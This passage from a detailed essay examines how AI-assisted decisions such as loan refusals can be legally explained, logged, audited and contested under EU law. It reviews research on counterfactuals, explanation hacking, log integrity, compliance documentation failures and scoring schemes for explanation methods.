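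The mismatch is real, but Engelfriet may overstate how hard it is to overcome in lending. A lender can argue that job tenure predicts repayment and that the law permits it to rely on such predictions, without claiming that long tenure causes people to repay. A statistical pattern can be part of a legal justification if someone at the lender supplies the legal standard and defends the statistics, since the model can't do either.

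Some computer scientists want explanations to have the structure of a legal argument. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, favour systems that represent arguments and how one can defeat another. They describe how to encode a precedent as one rule that favours the plaintiff, another that favours the defendant, and a priority rule that settles the conflict. In the loan example, a short time in the job could count against approval, a permanent contract could count in favour, and the priority rule could make the contract prevail. An applicant with a permanent contract would see what to argue. But if a neural network made the decision, it may not have used such rules, and the argument would then not describe how it reached the refusal.

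### Why the true causes still matter

A justification can be legally valid without being the real reason for the decision. Suppose the lender's model refuses applicants who earn €28,000 if they live in a district with many immigrants, and approves all others on that income. The lender sends the letter about instalments and living costs. Its figures are correct, and a lender could lawfully refuse on those grounds. The letter is still a pretext, and the applicant can't expose it by checking the law or the figures. They need to know what made the difference between a refusal and an approval.

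Górski accepts that an explanation can reveal that a model discriminates by age, and that the applicant can use this in court. For example, an attribution that assigns 40% of a rejection to the applicant's age of 55 would do little to justify the decision, but it would give the applicant strong initial evidence for a lawsuit.

The real reasons for a decision also matter in public law. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* quotes the legal scholars Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who hold that administrative law is concerned with reasons that count in favour of a decision "and which were actually considered" by the person who made it. A reason that an official could have had, but did not, does not count. US rules on refusal notices apply the same idea to private lenders. The comparison with judges therefore only partly supports Górski. A court does not need a record of a judge's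 brain activity, but it would set aside a judgment if it learned that the judge had taken a bribe, however good the written reasons were.

Grozdanovski (2024), in *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives*, ties the need for explanations to the right to a fair trial. That right includes equality of arms, the principle that each side must have a reasonable chance to present its case. Someone who sues over harm from an AI system has to argue about what caused the harm, and Grozdanovski concludes that they need explanations of how the system works and why it made the harmful decision. If they had only the company's statement that its decision was justified, they would have to build their argument on the company's account.

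An explanation that gives true causes of a decision helps someone contest it only if it includes the relevant cause. Huang and Grote consider the counterfactual "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview." It could support a demand to revoke the decision almost by itself. But a method designed for recourse would never produce it, because such methods look for small changes that the person can make. So one counterfactual can't be expected to serve both recourse and contestation. Huang and Grote argue that applicants should be able to rely on any counterfactual in which the decision is reversed, even if another requires a smaller change.

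Finding a counterfactual that reveals discrimination can take many tests. A system might reject a Black woman and also reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, yet accept a white man with the same record. With five protected characteristics, each with two possible values, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations of changes to check. An organisation that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can leave out every damaging one without saying anything false, a practice that Huang and Grote, following two other philosophers, call explanation hacking. Changing the entry for race would also fail to reveal discrimination if the model relied on postcodes that are closely correlated with race.

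Even correctly identifying the cause of a decision may be only part of a legal case. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs, and employers rejected him after personality tests. Suppose he would have been interviewed with a better test result. To claim discrimination, he would have to show this in order to establish that he was rejected over the test. But he would also have to show that his illness lowered the result and that it had little bearing on the work. Another applicant with the same score, who would also have been interviewed with a better one, might be unable to prove either.

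A pattern of outcomes can prove discrimination without any explanation. *Beyond Explanation* describes how the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission compared applicants' results at the tutoring company iTutorGroup and showed that its hiring software filtered out older people. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. The complaint about women returning to work also depends on approval rates and on the lender's justification, but a faithful explanation helps by identifying the two-year minimum as the requirement to challenge.

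### Checking explanations against statutes by computer

If explanations have to cite legal grounds, a computer can check some of them. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a system to do this for CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. A county that refuses or ends benefits must send the person a notice stating the legal basis. The system examines only the notice, not how the county reached its decision, so it works whether a caseworker or a machine made the decision.

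A "neuro-symbolic" system combines a neural network with formal logic. In this one, OpenAI's o1, a language model, translates each state regulation into a logical rule and stores it with its section number. It also translates the reasoning in the county's notice. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of statements can all be true together, then combines the rules, the notice, the decision and the facts of the case. If they conflict, it returns a small set of provisions responsible for the conflict.

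In the paper's worked example, San Diego County ended one man's benefits because his income exceeded the limit for a household of one. His monthly income was $2,678.41, made up of $728.11 in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits. The system compared this with the limit of $2,082 and found the notice consistent with the regulation. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla then changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the explanation. The solver reported a conflict and cited section 63-409.111, which contains the income limit.

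They tested the system on 50 notices from real appeals, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. They then reversed the decision in each notice to create 50 contradictory versions. The system classified about 98% of the 100 versions correctly, and its only errors concerned student status. It was less precise in identifying which provisions were responsible. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and extra provisions, it scored between 0.51 for income and 0.83 for citizenship. According to the paper, its lists consistently included the expected provision, so the lower scores suggest that they often also included others.

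The faulty notices in the test contained obvious contradictions, such as "Your income is too high, so we have approved your application." Any reader would notice this error, and a county is unlikely to send such a notice. The test included no subtler faults, such as a limit for the wrong household size or a missing exception, so it doesn't support the paper's claim that the method finds violations in explanations that look reasonable to human readers. Each test case also depended on a single provision, whereas real decisions often involve several. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that formal rules can't fully capture discretion and open-ended legal standards, and that errors in translation can affect the result.

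A notice can also be consistent when the decision is wrong. In the San Diego case, the man did not dispute the amounts, but said someone had told him his unemployment benefits would not count as income. The rule in the worked example only compares total income with the limit, and the system used the total without checking what should count towards it, so it did not examine his one objection. The hearing record cites a separate regulation that does count unemployment benefits as income, and he lost.

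For the refused loan applicant, a similar system could encode the lender's policy and the national rules on consumer credit. It would reject a letter that listed an income of €31,000 as below the €30,000 minimum, but it would accept one that listed the income as €28,000, even if the applicant's payslips showed €31,000 or the model had refused the loan because of where the applicant lives.

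## Logs, documentation and access for outside checking

A lender's refusal letter can be clear and consistent with the law but still false. An applicant who suspects this gains little from a second letter from the same lender. Applicants, regulators and courts need evidence that someone can check without taking the lender's word for it.

### Explanations between opponents

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two settings for explanations. In a cooperative setting, everyone wants the same thing, as when developers debug their own model or a company helps doctors use its skin cancer detection software well. In an adversarial setting, the two sides' interests conflict. A bank that refuses a loan knows that the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, so it has a reason to prefer an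 explanation that is hard to challenge.

A bank can get an explanation that suits it without lying. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model's decision has no single true reason and can be defensibly described in many ways. Whoever produces the explanation chooses the method, its settings and often the group of people to compare the applicant with. They also chose the model, and another might have predicted just as well. Each choice can change the explanation, and usually nobody can show that a particular choice was wrong. Other research has found that people can also manipulate explanations deliberately.

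To demonstrate the problem, Bordt and colleagues trained ordinary models on public datasets. One model used 12 facts about a person to predict whether they earned more than $50,000, and was right 87% of the time. Four explanation methods produced very different charts for the same prediction about the same person. SHAP gave a lot of weight to age, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the most weight to capital gains.

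Researchers found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a set of German credit records. When they tried counterfactuals that worked for one credit model on a second model of similar accuracy, fewer than half still worked. In another test, SHAP charts for a breast-cancer model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from charts for a model trained on random labels, which had learned nothing about cancer. A sensible-looking chart is therefore not evidence that the model works.

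The claim that there is no true reason goes too far for some explanations. Two charts can differ without either being false if, as Shanklin and colleagues argued, they answer different questions. Anyone who can run the model can check whether a statement such as "With €30,000 and two years in your job, you would have got the loan" is true. But the bank still decides which true statements to send. If it had to publish its method and settings in advance, it could no longer pick the most convenient explanation for each applicant, though it could still choose a method that suited it overall. Bordt and colleagues expect models that people can read directly to be less prone to this problem, but they knew of no research that had tested such models where the parties have opposing interests.

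### What a log of the refusal has to contain

A log has an advantage over an explanation the lender writes later because the system creates each entry at the time of the decision, before anyone knows whether the applicant will complain.

The simple log entry in the running example left out when the decision was made and which minimums were in force. Suppose the lender raised its minimum income from €27,000 to €30,000 in March. In February, the applicant's €28,000 would have been enough, and only the short time in the job would have caused the refusal. A letter that gave income as a reason would be false for a decision made in February and true for one made in April, and nobody could tell from that log entry which month the decision was made.

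A fuller entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry for the applicant | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their sources | €28,000, from last year's tax return; one year in job, from the application form | Compare them with payslips and the employment contract |
| Model version | Version 3 | Ask the supplier which version it was running |
| Thresholds | €30,000 and two years | Look for approved applicants below either minimum |
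| Output | Refuse | Run a stored copy of version 3 on the same inputs |
| Human action | Officer opened the file at 10:04 and confirmed at 10:09 | Question the officer and compare other records of who opened the file |
| Time | 14 April 2026, 10:03 | Compare it with the date of the letter and the supplier's records |

A version number in a log is only useful if someone has kept a copy of that version. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) reports that companies often record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the thresholds or any later processing of the output. If the service uses a language model, they may also fail to record the prompt and the documents the system retrieved. Suppliers update or replace the models they host, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

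Regulators may need less than this. *prEN 18229-1*, a draft logging standard from CEN, one of Europe's official standards bodies, defines a system as traceable under the AI Act if its logs let an authority or the provider verify that it was operating as the version on the market should, and within its intended purpose. A log showing that version 3 ran throughout April without faults could meet that definition without containing enough information to reconstruct the decision to refuse one applicant.

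### Intact, complete and true

A log is intact if nobody has altered it since the system wrote it. It is complete if it covers everything it should, and accurate if its entries match what happened. The draft standard defines "integrity" as accuracy and completeness, following an older information-security standard. A supplier that promises "log integrity" may mean only that nobody can edit the log unnoticed, so a buyer should ask whether the promise also covers accuracy and completeness.

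Computer scientists have good methods for showing that a log is intact. The lender can calculate a hash for each entry, a short code that depends on the entry's whole content. If someone changes 28,000 to 38,000, the code no longer matches. Each code can also depend on the previous one, so that after a change to one entry, none of the later codes match either. The lender could still change an entry and recalculate all the codes, so it should regularly deposit the latest code with an outsider.

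Kurz and Magg (2025), in *Compliant AI Infrastructure for Regulated Finance*, propose a logging system for financial firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. It would timestamp every action by an AI agent, every compliance check and every approval, and store them in a shared ledger. The ledger would also provide proof that it contains a given entry. They point out that people can edit ordinary logs afterwards or disclose only parts of them.

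These methods prove that an entry existed by a certain time and has not changed since, but not that it was accurate. If a clerk mistyped the applicant's income as €28,000, the ledger preserves the mistake.

The codes also do not prove that the log is complete. Deleting an entry would break the chain of codes, but a decision that the system never logged leaves no gap. To detect the omission, an auditor needs a count from another source. If a postal company delivered 10,000 refusal letters in April and the log contains 9,940 refusals, 60 are missing. Matching totals would be reassuring only if the lender had no control over the postal company's count.

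### What a technical file proves

Article 11 of the AI Act will require a dated technical file. This file can show that the provider compared approval rates for women and men before selling the system, or that it knew about a weakness and sold the system anyway. It also commits the provider to a description that others can compare with the product.

The test results in a technical file describe groups of people. In *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, Damen, Wiersma and colleagues built a credit model to illustrate explanation methods for internal auditors and tested it on 200 loans. The model was right about 74% of them, but 38 of the 59 borrowers it labelled as bad risks were actually good ones. Even if a technical file reported all these figures correctly, a refused applicant could not learn from it whether they were one of the 38.

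The file also describes the system as the provider supplied it, but the lender may have changed the settings. If the lender raised the documented minimum from €30,000 to €32,000, the system would refuse someone with €31,000 and three years in their job, although the documented rule would approve them. An outsider who also had a log of the settings and inputs could apply the rule as the lender configured it and check whether it led to the refusal.

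Many documentation files may not even describe the system adequately. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that AI developers often regard documentation as optional and time-consuming, and that the requirements are less clear and less strictly enforced than in healthcare. Article 43 of the AI Act lets providers of credit-scoring systems assess conformity without an outside body, so once the duties apply, a regulator may be the first outsider to read the file critically.

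### When the paperwork and the product diverge

Carmakers have relied on compliance documents for much longer than AI companies. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Deka and Sarkar, 2026) collects 13 failures of such documents that became public between 2012 and 2024.

Volkswagen's emissions case is a clear example of a product that differed from its paperwork. The cars ran their full emissions controls only during official tests. Comparing the US certification documents with one another could not have revealed this, because they were complete and consistent and their emissions figures were real measurements. University researchers raised questions, and regulators then measured the cars outside test conditions.

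In other cases, the company tested something other than what it sold. Employees of General Motors in India set aside specially tuned engines for inspections. Toyota Industries measured the power of three diesel engines running different software from the production version. An AI provider would create the same problem if it documented tests of version 3 while its customers were using version 4.

Nissan recalled about 1.2 million vehicles because staff without the required certification had routinely signed off final inspections. The cars had been inspected, but the people who approved them had no authority to do so. Similarly, if a log shows that a loan officer "confirmed" a refusal, a regulator should ask whether that officer had the authority to overrule the model.

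Kobe Steel rewrote inspection data for aluminium and copper, affecting some 500 customers. These customers ended up with false certificates in their records because they relied on the company's own validation. The metals industry also has a stricter type of certificate, which someone independent of the manufacturer must countersign.

Routine document checks uncovered none of the 13 failures. Companies reported seven themselves, regulators found two, and customers or other outsiders found two. The remaining two emerged through accidents and an internal investigation. Deka and Sarkar acknowledge that their sample leaves out most of the successful checks, because the news seldom becomes public when a customer catches a bad certificate. They also work for a company that develops software for compliance documents. The Volkswagen case alone shows that a regulator can't infer from consistent documents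 that a product conforms.

Deka and Sarkar recommend keeping records that reveal tampering and measuring anything important a second time, independently of the original author. They concede that neither would stop a determined fabricator, though both would make fabrication harder.

### Evidence split between organisations

The applicant asks the lender for an explanation, but the lender may not have the evidence. Jankov and Piernot describe an AI-assisted decision as the result of a chain of models, data sources, software services, business rules and human actions, often controlled by different organisations. In the loan example, the lender has the application and the officer's notes, while the software company has the stored versions of the model. A hosting company may be the only one that knows which version was running at 10:03, and a credit bureau may have supplied a figure for existing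 debts.

In the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court solved a simpler version of this problem by placing the duty to explain on the company that had the information. That solution works less well if four companies each hold part of the evidence and none can reconstruct the refusal alone.

Companies may also delete evidence before anyone asks for it. The AI Act will require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The Austrian mail-order customer first asked about a 2019 score in April 2021. A company that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted them by then. Where a system can cause irreversible harm, the draft logging standard would require logs to be kept longer, until people have had time to identify the harm and its cause.

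A lender can deal with much of this in the purchase contract, which can require the supplier to keep old versions of the system, record every change of settings and hand over the evidence for a disputed decision within a fixed time. A small lender may not have the bargaining power to get these terms from a large supplier. If it buys the system anyway, it will have to explain decisions that it may be unable to reconstruct.

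### Queries, documents and full access

Bordt and colleagues compare two levels of access for an outside examiner. At the lower level, the examiner can submit invented applications and see the decisions and explanations. At the higher level, the examiner also gets the source code, the model and the training data. In many real checks, the examiner starts with only documents.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains open |
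|---|---|---|
| Queries | How the system treats applications that the auditor chooses, and whether its explanations fit its outputs | Whether the same version decided past cases; how the developers built it; rare exceptions |
| Documents and logs | What the organisation recorded and when, and whether its records agree | Whether the system behaves as described |
| Code, model and training data | Whether a stored version reproduces the logged outputs, and what changes if the auditor retrains it | Whether the inputs were true; whether the officer studied the file |

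Queries are powerful because the auditor designs the test. To look for sex discrimination, the auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in sex, or compare approval rates on a dataset that the lender did not choose. But queries can miss rare rules. Suppose the model treats one application in a thousand differently because of an unusual combination of details. The chance that n random queries all miss it is

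P(miss) = 0.999ⁿ

which is about 37% for 1,000 queries and 5% for 3,000. If the model is a short list of rules, an auditor with full access can simply read the exception. If it is a large neural network, even full access may not reveal it.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations become useless once an examiner can query the system, because the examiner can test the decisions directly. This is persuasive when a regulator is looking for discrimination by a lender, since the lender has no interest in choosing an explanation that reveals it. But explanations are still needed where the law requires true reasons for a refusal. A false explanation is then itself the breach, so the regulator has to compare the lender's explanation with the system. Applicants also need the explanation because they usually can't query the system themselves.

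Full access also has limits. The examiner can check whether the developers implemented an explanation method properly, but can't prove that it was the one correct method. And if the model predicts well, it is hard to argue that they should have used different training data or settings. Bordt and colleagues add that an outsider would need a lot of staff time to examine a system built by a large team, and might still fail.

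Damen and colleagues, who work for the consultancy Protiviti, are more optimistic about explanations in audits. They think that internal auditors can use them to check transparency, human oversight and fairness, provided the explanations are clear and reliable. This is compatible with the less optimistic view, because an internal auditor can choose the method, repeat the analysis and question the developers, which makes the setting more cooperative. But Verma and colleagues note that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible and independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. A SHAP analysis may help a lender's own auditor find a fault, but if the lender shows a regulator the same analysis as proof that there are no faults, the regulator has to rely on the lender's account.

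The access an auditor needs depends on the legal duty they are checking. To check one refusal, they usually need only the log and the ability to rerun the stored version of the system with altered figures, not the source code or training data. To check a complaint about women returning to work, they need outcomes for many applicants. To investigate how a defect arose, they may need all of these.

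### European standards for logs and documentation

The AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Once a reference to such a standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, a system that conforms to the standard is presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers.

Most of these standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that they could skip the final formal vote on a standard if the earlier consultation had gone well, and deal with comments from it in the next version. This saves time, but a standard could come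 into use with faults that experts had already pointed out.

The only harmonised standard to appear so far is EN 18286:2026, on quality management, which the Commission announced on 19 October (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). It covers how a provider organises its work, including its procedures for maintaining documentation, as Smith describes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Following the standard gives a provider evidence of good procedures, but it can't establish that a particular log entry is true.

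Two logging standards are being developed. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical basis, and the European standard, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the AI Act (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). In June 2026 the international standard had reached its final draft, and the European one had just gone out for consultation. The catalogue entry for the European draft lists its publication date as 30 May 2027, about six months before the high-risk rules start to apply to credit scoring. Until a logging standard is in force, a supplier that advertises "Article 12-compliant logs" is relying on its own reading of the Act.

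On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Privacy, cost and secrecy

A log detailed enough to reconstruct a loan refusal contains the applicant's income, employer and debts. The GDPR requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to delete them when the purpose has ended, so a lender can't keep everything forever just because there might be an audit. Removing all identifying details would protect applicants, but then nobody could find the entry for a particular complaint. As a compromise, the lender can replace names with codes and store the key separately, where only auditors and staff who handle complaints can access it.

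Cost is a reasonable objection too. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the earlier European draft of the international standard, acknowledges that logging adds complexity and expense and can slow a system down, and warns that developers can't fully know what is worth recording until the system is in use. A complete entry for the two-condition rule takes a few lines, but a language model that reads an applicant's bank statements would generate far more. Kurz and Magg cite evidence from Austria that fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller firms. The lender could save money by keeping full records of refusals and shorter ones of approvals, but an auditor would then lack the detail on approvals needed to compare the two groups.

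Secrecy is a better argument for restricting access to records than for not keeping them. Thresholds in a log can reveal the lender's rule, and a supplier may fear that an auditor will pass its model to a competitor. But the supplier can let the auditor run the stored model on the supplier's own computers, under a duty of confidentiality, just as an organisation can show its secrets to a judge without publishing them. The auditor would still need some assurance that the stored model is the one used to refuse the applicant. A hash of the model file, deposited with an outsider on the day the lender started using the model, would help show this.

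## Scoring explanation methods against legal duties

A lender has to choose an explanation method before it has refused anyone, so it has no refusal letters to test. Research gives limited help because, as Hummel and colleagues observe, most studies rate methods by technical metrics rather than by how well they serve regulation. A few researchers have tried to connect these metrics to regulation, and some of them calculate a score.

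### From the duty to the method and back

Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues list ten requirements for an explanation, five from computer science and five that they derive from EU law.

| Requirement | Question to answer |
|---|---|
| Complexity (technical) | How easily can the reader understand the explanation? |
| Fidelity (technical) | How often does it predict the model's output? |
| Accuracy (technical) | How often does it predict the true outcome in new cases? |
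| Robustness (technical) | Do similar people get similar explanations? |
| Homogeneity (technical) | Is fidelity equally high for different groups? |
| Normativity (legal) | What information do the applicable laws demand? |
| Purposefulness (legal) | What should the explanation achieve? |
| Truthfulness (legal) | Is it accurate and complete? |
| Intelligibility (legal) | Are the wording and format clear? |
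| Accessibility (legal) | Can people obtain it easily? |

They arrange these requirements in three steps. Normativity and purposefulness come first because they determine what the explanation must contain, and therefore which methods can supply it. For example, if a refused applicant wants to contest the decision, these two requirements rule out methods that give only global explanations. Next, the lender checks the explanation against the technical requirements and the other three legal ones. Finally, the lender returns to the laws it started from. If the explanation reveals the two-year minimum, the lender may also need approval rates for women and men, and the process starts again.

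Homogeneity, meaning that explanations are equally accurate across groups, is easy to overlook when the overall accuracy rate is high. If a lender's letters give the true reasons to 95% of 8,000 older applicants but only 70% of 2,000 younger ones, the overall rate is still 90%.

Accuracy fits legal duties less well. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues think legal truthfulness requires both accuracy and fidelity, but the two conflict whenever the model is wrong, and the lender has to explain the decision it actually made.

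The mapping has no pass mark. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues regard the legal requirements as qualitative by nature, so two compliance officers could follow the same steps and disagree about whether a letter is clear enough. A court would probably take a qualitative approach too, but the lender can't use it to decide which method to buy.

### A compliance score for the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues turn a similar mapping into numbers. They went through 30 surveys covering more than 100 explanation methods, focused on the most cited methods, and rated ten of them on seven properties. A rating of 1 means the method does not have the property, and 5 means it fully does.

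A lawyer on the team then worked out which properties each provision of the AI Act requires. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, an optional one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. Somewhat oddly, an optional property counts for more than a partly required one.

Before scoring, a filter removes methods with the wrong scope or timing. Article 86 concerns one decision that the lender has already made, so the filter removes partial dependence plots, because they show how the model's average output changes with a feature such as income. Article 11 concerns documenting the whole system in advance, which excludes LIME, anchors and counterfactual methods.

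The seven properties fall into three categories: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. For each provision, the calculation is

category score = Σ (legal weight × property score) / Σ (legal weights)

compliance score = average of the category scores

The table shows the ratings that count for Article 86, with the legal weights in brackets. Faithfulness covers false and missing reasons, robustness covers stability and resistance to manipulation, and complexity covers only brevity. RuleSHAP summarises a model as if-then rules selected with SHAP's help, CEM looks for the few facts that had to be present or absent for the decision, and DiCE generates counterfactuals.

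| Method | No false reasons (1) | No missing reasons (1) | Stability (1) | Resistance to manipulation (0.5) | Brevity (1) | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| CEM | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.40 |

Sovrano and colleagues print the top three totals, and the others follow from their formula. The printed figures result from dividing each rating by 5. SHAP therefore gets

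(1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.80

For Anchors, faithfulness is (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.70 and robustness is (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6)/1.5 = 0.33. With full marks for brevity, the total is

(0.70 + 0.33 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.68

### How brevity makes up for instability

Anchors ranks second for Article 86 despite the lowest possible rating for stability, which Sovrano and colleagues mark as mandatory. Stability matters in the loan example, where two applicants each earn €28,000 and have one year in the job. Because Anchors searches randomly, one letter might attribute the decision to income and the other to job tenure. If the applicants compared letters, they could reasonably wonder whether the lender had treated them alike.

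Because the scores are averaged, a method can make up for a low score on one legal requirement with a high score on another, and brevity is an especially easy way to do this. Each category counts for a third of the total. Brevity is the only property in its category, so it determines a full third, while the absence of false reasons shares its category and determines a sixth. An extra point for brevity therefore raises the total twice as much as an extra point for avoiding false reasons, although under the paper's interpretation, the law requires both.

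The conversion of ratings is generous, because a method that does not exhibit a property at all still earns 1/5, or 0.2, for it. But Anchors would still rank second if the lowest rating earned nothing. Its score would fall to 0.60, while RuleSHAP, CEM and DiCE would all fall to 0.58.

Setting a minimum score for every mandatory property would solve the problem. With a minimum of 3, only SHAP and RuleSHAP would remain eligible for Article 86. Sovrano and colleagues come close to this idea when they write that engineers can choose a method once the "minimum thresholds for each property" are fixed, but their formula has none. They defend partial credit as a way to avoid crude yes-or-no checklists. Partial credit is reasonable for comparing methods that all meet the minimum, but it is a poor model of a legal duty, because a lender that gives a false reason can't defend itself on the grounds that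 its letter was short.

The filter has a similar weakness, because it only requires some overlap between a method and a provision. Articles 13 and 14 call for explanations of both the whole system and single outputs, yet partial dependence plots pass and come third with a score of 0.65. A loan officer deciding whether to overrule one refusal would learn little from a curve that averages over all applicants.

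An older approach, by Sheh and Monteath, sorts explanations into categories and matches them to the needs of an application, without using averages. For example, they distinguish identifying which attributes the model used from describing how it used them. "Income and time in job" only identifies attributes, while "income below €30,000" describes how the model used one. A method that can't supply the kind of explanation an application needs is unsuitable, whatever its other merits.

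### Where the ratings come from

Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o to estimate the ratings. They then checked the estimates against the research literature, reread it to settle disagreements, and changed every estimate. The ratings are comparative, so a 5 means a method did better than the others on the list, not that it met an independent standard.

The paper's sensitivity test raised and lowered the legal weights by up to 0.2, and the order of the leading methods did not change. But the test did not vary the ratings, which are less certain than the weights. If Anchors had a 2 instead of a 3 for missing reasons, its score would be 0.64 and it would drop from second place to fifth. A reviewer could easily justify that change, because an anchor for the refused applicant leaves out either income or job tenure.

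SHAP's lead depends on its two top ratings for faithfulness. These are hard to reconcile with the research on rival criteria for faithfulness, in which exact Shapley values sometimes give no weight to a feature that mattered. If both ratings were 3 and the others stayed the same, SHAP would score 0.67 and Anchors would rank first.

The score also omits much of what Article 86 requires. The lender has to explain what role the system played in the decision, and SHAP can't detect whether the loan officer opened the file. None of the seven properties covers whether an explanation states the minimums. The paper excludes by design how organisations present explanations to readers, so its closest measure of whether an explanation suits its audience is a rating for brevity. It also counts fairness as part of faithfulness, so a method that works worse for women than for men loses no points specifically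 for that.

Sovrano and colleagues warn readers not to interpret the scores "as proof of legal compliance". They offer the scores as indicators for choosing promising methods, which then need careful implementation, human oversight and documentation. But they also suggest reading a score as "a percentage of regulatory alignment", which is easy to misunderstand. A score of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of SHAP explanations comply with Article 86, or that any of them do.

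A different list of properties could change the ranking. *XAI Desiderata* (Němeček, Krutský and colleagues, 2025) points out that Fresz and colleagues arrived at their 17 properties by adding five to an earlier list of twelve. The properties needed also vary between areas of law, so no single ranking would hold for all of them.

### Scoring the whole appeal process

*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) scores the whole system, including the procedure for challenging it, because an applicant who receives a good explanation may still have nowhere to send an objection. The paper defines contestability as the ability of affected people to challenge, scrutinise and influence a system's decisions, and measures it with a questionnaire on eight properties.

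| Property | Weight | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | A model that people can read directly |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | End users can contest decisions |
| Traceability | 0.12 | Detailed, accessible logs that the organisation keeps long enough |
| Safeguards | 0.12 | Some mechanism against harmful decisions |
| Adaptivity | 0.10 | Regular updates in response to feedback |
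| Auditing | 0.10 | An independent external audit |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | Ten practical features, such as free appeals and clear deadlines |
| Explanation quality | 0.07 | Top ratings from users on ten statements |

Each result becomes a fraction of the maximum, and the weighted fractions add up to a score between 0 and 1. In one of the paper's examples, a bank uses an opaque credit model and explains refusals with LIME. The bank gives applicants brief reasons such as "insufficient credit history". They can appeal online for free, but only in English, and an answer often takes more than 30 days.

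Moreira and colleagues give this bank a score of about 0.44, but the eight contributions in their table add up to 0.51. They report that the easier improvements would raise the score to 0.62, but the contributions would then add up to 0.80. About half of the rise comes from doubling the mark for explainability. The questionnaire reserves that mark for readable models, and none of these improvements replaces the bank's opaque model.

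The scores also depend a lot on the judgment of the person filling in the questionnaire. The bank gets 1 out of 2 for openness because only applicants can start a challenge, yet the questionnaire defines 1 as meaning that only experts can start one and 2 as meaning that end users can. The bank gets full marks for safeguards although it gives no guarantee against retaliation. Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the assessments are subjective.

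As with the compliance score, a system can score well without meeting the essential requirement. Suppose a lender has a readable model, perfect logs and an external auditor, but accepts no challenges to its decisions. It loses 0.12 for openness and 0.07 for ease of contestation, but can still score 0.81. That is slightly more than the bank would score after its easier improvements, even though the bank's applicants can appeal.

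The paper's formal definition of contestability is better protected against this. One of its terms is the success rate of the group whose challenges succeed least often, and a lender can't raise that term by listening only to the other groups. But if a lender refuses only people it should refuse, their challenges ought to fail, and the resulting success rate of zero would count against the lender.

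The questionnaire covers things that ratings of explanation methods miss, such as whether an appeal is free, how long it takes and whether a second person can hear it. These all affect an applicant's chances. A lender could ignore the total score and use the ten practical features to find gaps to close.

### What people need in a dispute

*Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (Mansi, Karusala and Riedl, 2025) starts by dividing the people who might end up in a dispute into three groups: those who make decisions with an AI system's help, those subject to the decisions, and the lawyers who represent either side. It does not propose a score.

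The paper also distinguishes legally informative material, which tells people about laws and rights, from legally actionable material, which can serve as evidence later even if it contains no law. For the refused applicant, informative material would include the sentence "You can ask for a person to review this decision." The paper's example of actionable material is a doctor's notes, which can become evidence in a malpractice suit. The lender's equivalent is the log entry showing that the income figure came from last year's tax return.

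An explanation can tell applicants their rights without giving them evidence to use in a challenge, or the reverse. A letter that lists every right of appeal but no figures gives the applicant nothing to argue with. A log may contain plenty of evidence, but an applicant who has never heard of the right to a review may not know what to do with it. Even lawyers who get access to a system may be unable to interpret the results. Mansi and colleagues cite research on public defenders who had performance evaluations of forensic software and still struggled to build a case against it.

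According to *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), computer scientists want explanations that people can act on, while lawyers want to look inside a system to prevent injury or determine who was at fault.

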